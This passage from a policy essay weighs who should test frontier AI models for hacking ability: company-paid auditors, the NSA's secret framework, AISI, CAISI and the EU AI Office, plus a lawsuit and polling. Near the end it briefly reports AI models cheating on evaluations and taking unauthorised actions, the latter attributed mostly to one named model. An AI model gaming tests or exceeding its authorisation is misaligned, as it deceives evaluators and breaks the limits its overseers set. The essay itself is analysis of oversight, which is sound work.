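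Under the Illinois law, a company can't quietly drop the audit when it becomes inconvenient, as it can under the accord, but it can still hire the auditor itself.

### The company chooses and pays

An auditor can have a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose it charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for ten years. If the client leaves because of a harsh report in the first year, the auditor loses $9 million in future fees. Banning pay that depends on the findings doesn't remove this pressure, because the company can pay for the harsh report in full and hire someone else the next year.

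Non-profits also depend on developers, though for access rather than money. METR needs access to unreleased models, which only their developers can provide. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not address a developer's ability to use future access as leverage. The pressure is probably greatest for hacking tests, since so few companies have frontier models to test.

Financial auditing shows how company-paid audits can be useful and how they can fail. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law requires the audits and the firms have to follow common standards. Those rules didn't stop the auditor of Enron, an American energy company, from approving misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar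 "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

They also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Their third assurance level requires someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. So if the six companies pay their new auditors directly, those audits can't go beyond the second level, however good the auditors are.

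Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that auditors need records a company made at the time of each decision, because oversight that depends on later explanations starts too late. The summer's accidents support this. Anthropic found its fourth incident months later only because it still had the transcripts.

A poorly designed audit could make things worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that such an audit may protect AI companies more than the public. If a hacking victim sued a company, for example, the company could point to a clean audit that never examined the relevant danger.

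### Separating the money from the company

Tech Policy Press suggests that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members providing the first money. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so if it also decided who got the money, evaluators would have to worry about offending all of its members.

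The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If companies could still choose from the accredited list, they could favour lenient evaluators. The clearinghouse could prevent this by assigning an evaluator to each company.

In October the Federation of American Scientists made a separate proposal for the NSA's classified testing. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres do long-term technical work for the government under special contracts. The proposal names centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, as well as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure buildings and contracts with the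 department.

Under the plan, the centres would assess whether a model meets the NSA's standard for hacking ability, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from developers. The plan would add time and cost, but the Federation considers this manageable because the staff and facilities already exist.

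This would remove more of the developer's influence over the assessor than the other plans would. It would also give the NSA's director an expert second opinion, which the present order doesn't require. But the Defense Department pays the centres and oversees the NSA, so the assessor would depend on the same department as the agency whose judgement it was checking. In 2026 that department was also in a public dispute with Anthropic, one of the main companies whose models the centres would assess. The centres would be more independent if Congress funded them through a civilian agency, though they would still need the Defense Department's secure facilities or new ones of their own.

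## Whose results deserve public trust?

Most testers, including the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as assessors, avoid depending on one interested party only by relying on another. "Legitimate" can therefore mean several things, four of which matter here.

A tester is independent of the developer if it would not lose fees, future contracts or access to the next model over a bad result. It is independent of political direction if no president or minister can choose which findings the public sees. It is open to checking if outsiders can find its mistakes, which requires knowing roughly how it ran the test. It has a lawful mandate if a legislature gave it the job and a court or parliament can make it explain a decision.

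The ratings in this table are judgements about how things stood in early December 2026.

| Tester | Independence from the developer | Independence from political direction | Openness to checking | Lawful mandate and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None: it tests its own product | Medium: it writes its own results but needs the government's favour | Medium: it publishes system cards but keeps most of the evidence | Low: it answers mainly to its own board |
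| CAISI | Medium: public money, but it needs consent | Low: officials paused its reports | Medium for Chinese models, low for American ones | Low: no statute for its testing |
| AISI | Medium: public money, but it needs consent | Medium: no known interference, but no legal protection | High: it publishes methods, scores and its own mistakes | Medium: no statute, but ministers answer to Parliament |
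| NSA | Medium: public money, but it needs consent and wants to use the models | Low: it works under the president | Low: it publishes no results | Low: an executive order, with no appeal |
| EU AI Office | High: it can demand access and impose fines | Medium: it belongs to a political body under trade pressure | Unknown: it has published no test | High: a statute and review by courts |
| Private auditors | Low: the company usually chooses and pays | High: they work outside government | Medium: it depends on the contract | Low, but higher in Illinois |

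A strength in one column doesn't cancel a weakness in another, so adding up the ratings would be a mistake. For example, a tester that nobody can influence may still be wrong, and nobody will discover the error if it publishes nothing.

The NSA rates low for accountability even though congressional committees oversee it, because those committees do much of their work in secret and the White House order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. The AI Office has the best legal position, but the European Commission also negotiates trade with Washington and could soften a case for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

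### The argument over secrecy

The case for secret tests is partly that attackers could learn from published tasks and developers could train for them, which is why AISI hides its most dangerous ones. Detailed results may also show attackers which software a model can break. A company that knew the threshold could aim to score just below it to avoid a review, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

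Critics reply that nobody can correct a standard they can't see. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, says the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks, or see who is helping shape the framework. The Next Web argues that secret benchmarks and thresholds, combined with the 30-day government preview, create a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. Tech Policy Press contrasts this secrecy with government drug approvals, car safety checks and environmental permits, which use some mix of published criteria, public consultation and records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

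The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug company gains little from knowing how a clinical trial works, while a developer could use a leaked hacking test to defeat it. But the two sides are mostly arguing about different documents. The reasons for secrecy apply much more to the tasks and the exact threshold than to the framework, which covers matters such as who may take part, how long a review lasts and who gets early access.

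The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already publishes the rules of a partly secret test. It stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants to test their guards. Its regulations describe in general terms the attackers a plant must be able to stop, but the commission keeps details of their numbers, weapons and tactics secret. It also reports to Congress every year and releases a version of the report to the public.

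The NSA could describe its threshold in words, as OpenAI does, and state how many attempts and how much computing power each model gets and whether the safeguards are off. AISI already publishes such details about its own tests, with no known harm. The NSA could also report each year how many models it tested and how many exceeded the threshold. It would keep the tasks, the exact cut-off and any unpatched flaws secret.

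Whether to name the covered models is harder to decide. Criminals would learn from a list which models are most worth stealing, but developers often announce that themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) opened a lawsuit on 1 September against the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. The non-profit, which campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, had used the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August to request the framework's text, its legal basis and the participants' names. It had also requested similar records about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's order created.

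Protect Democracy argues that secrecy blocks the usual ways of holding a government to account, because Congress can't oversee rules it hasn't seen and courts can't review actions they can't identify. The group did not request the classified benchmark or threshold, so the test itself would stay secret even if the group got everything it asked for.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the court to make the government hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. It argued that each new model passes through the secret review before anyone can examine the rules, and that California legislators were working on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses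 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's reply of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page.

| Record | Length | Government's main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cyber threat information, and internal deliberation |
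| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the same information-sharing law, and commercial confidentiality |

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with an official's comments to reporters in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The exemption the government cites covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been wrong. But officials had already gone through the text with company staff on 4 August, and those staff would normally have needed security clearances to see a classified document.

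Bot Mutiny reports that the 28 messages in the list of records identify partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a "covered model". That suggests the government was treating at least one model as covered, although the NSA has never publicly designated one. Officials may have been using the term loosely, since the earliest messages predate the framework by five weeks. They also wrote that the names came from confidential customer lists, so companies probably proposed partners and the government decided which to approve.

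The government cited only one record on the programme's legal basis, the draft order from May. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withheld records by 6 November. A judge can read such records in private and order the government to release any part that doesn't qualify for an exemption.

### The companies and countries left out

Reporters disagree about how many companies heard the rules in August. Nolan cites a source who said only a handful were in the room, while Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that various smaller companies attended as well as the largest. They may be describing different meetings, since officials held several that day.

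Companies that weren't invited have a practical complaint as well as a democratic one. A large developer that has heard the framework can plan its launch around the review, while a smaller one has to guess whether its model is covered. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Nolan found that smaller and open-source developers fear the rules will entrench the firms that helped shape them.

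The same problem affects the choice of trusted partners. Getting a strong model weeks early lets a security firm find and fix more flaws for its customers than its rivals can, and Protect Democracy points out that those rivals can't learn why the government left them out. Independent programmers who maintain widely used free software seem to have no way to apply, though many of the flaws will be in their code. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an applicant does, which would reveal nothing about the test.

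Allied governments that can't see the standard also have to guess how far to trust an American assurance. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. AISI's experience in September gave allies reason to be careful.

### One official who sets and applies the threshold

The Federation of American Scientists objects that if the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, no outside expert can catch errors.

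Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and a new model scores 58. The director might have a good reason to lower the threshold to 55, such as learning that weaker models are more dangerous than the agency thought. But the director might also lower it because the agency wants early access to this model, or raise it to favor a company with friends in the White House. Neither the company nor outsiders could tell which reason the director had acted on.

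Having one official in charge does speed up decisions and give Congress one person to question. The director must also consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration, and being consulted doesn't let them block a decision. The Federation's model is FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for approving cloud services. Outside assessors test a service, and government officials then decide whether to authorise it.

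As a cheaper safeguard, the NSA could commit to a threshold before each test without revealing it. The agency would put the threshold, the tasks and a long random number in a file, run the file through a hash function to produce a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody could work out the file's contents from the string, but changing even one digit of the threshold would produce a different string. A judge, congressional committee or cleared auditor who later saw the file could repeat the calculation and confirm that the agency hadn't changed the threshold after seeing the score. This check wouldn't show whether the threshold was sensible.

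### A tester that also uses software flaws

The NSA's two jobs, defence and spying, often involve the same kinds of flaw. If a model found an unknown flaw in a popular router during an NSA test, the agency's defenders would want the manufacturer to fix it, but its spies might want to keep the flaw secret so they could use it against foreign governments that have the same router.

The danger of keeping a flaw secret became clear in 2017, when hackers published EternalBlue, a tool for attacking Windows that former officials said the NSA had used for years. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The WannaCry attack then used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals and businesses around the world.

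Through the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. The NSA runs the process's secretariat. Trump's order doesn't mention it or explain who owns a flaw that a company's model finds while the NSA is testing it. The order does call for limits on how the government may use submitted models, which could stop the agency from spying with a test copy. Any such limits would be in the framework that officials are withholding.

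The NSA has only an advisory role in the Treasury's clearinghouse for flaws, which reduces the conflict a little. A clear rule would reduce it more, such as requiring the NSA to report every flaw found during a test to the clearinghouse within a few days, with no exception for intelligence. The agency would lose some useful flaws, but companies would have less reason to fear that submitting a model could leave their products open to attack.

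The effect of this conflict on the test score is harder to predict. An agency that wants early access has a reason to set the threshold low, while one that wants to hide how useful a model is has a reason to stay silent. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill for civilian-led oversight, argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reports. A civilian agency could still draw on the NSA's expertise, as AISI draws on the NCSC's.

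### Governments that promote their own AI industry

Trump opens the same order by promising to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" and not to overregulate its developers. The officials who run the test therefore have instructions to help the companies they are testing. CAISI has a similar double role.

Government testers may be more lenient with American models than with Chinese ones. AISI got similar results for GLM-5.2, which is some reassurance about CAISI's scores but not about what CAISI chooses to publish. Even if every number in its reports on Chinese models is accurate, selective publication could give readers a lopsided picture.

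Political direction can also work against an American company. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge found the government's actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, "illegal and baseless". The ruling wasn't about model testing, but the NSA belongs to the department that applied the label. If the agency gave an Anthropic model a bad result, the company couldn't easily tell whether the result was fair or another punishment. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also cites past retaliation against AI companies as a reason not to trust the administration blindly.

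Britain and the EU promote their AI industries too, and AISI's minister also holds a post in the business department. Britain and the EU have a smaller stake in the results because few frontier developers are British or European. But a British government that wants American companies to invest also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained that it put promotion first. In 1974 Congress split the two jobs and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Splitting them for AI would also require a law, because CAISI's role currently depends on whoever runs the Commerce Department.

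### Can a tester that needs goodwill publish bad news?

AISI has published results that are unflattering to developers. Its July report on cheating named the models, and its August incident report attributed most of the unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. These reports are better evidence of independence than its reports on hacking ability, since a high hacking score also shows that a model is powerful, which is good publicity for its developer.

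Anthropic's refusals to submit a model came about a month after the August report. No public evidence connects the two, and the reported cause was the White House's request. But a company that wanted to punish AISI could have withheld a model in the same way, and AISI would have had no legal recourse.

Readers of AISI's published reports also can't tell what it chose to leave out. Keeping quiet about weaknesses in safeguards gives developers time to fix the problems, but it also spares the developers embarrassment. AISI has not publicly advised a company against releasing a particular model. It may never have thought a model should be held back, or it may have decided that it would lose access to the next model if it said so.

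The agreements could make candour less risky. A developer could promise to let AISI publish its main findings within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with delays only for unpatched flaws. AISI could also list every major model it asked for and didn't get. A company could still refuse, but the public would know. CAISI could use the same terms if its government let it publish.

The NSA doesn't face this difficulty in the same way, because it doesn't publish its results. The AI Office is better placed because it can legally demand a model even from a company it has just criticised.

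### Whom do people trust?

No major poll appears to have asked Americans who should test AI models for hacking ability. The closest is Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked people in October to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI.

| Body | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the industry | 48% |
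| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

The low figure for companies fits other pollsters' findings. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll that also found little confidence in either political party to manage AI.

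These answers don't show which tester is most accurate, and few respondents are likely to have heard of AISI or CAISI. Making rules, as a regulator does, is also a different job from testing. Even so, the results are awkward for both of the main American arrangements, in which companies test themselves and the administration runs a secret review. The popularity of independent experts doesn't necessarily help private auditors, because people who picked experts outside the industry may not have meant experts whom the industry hires.
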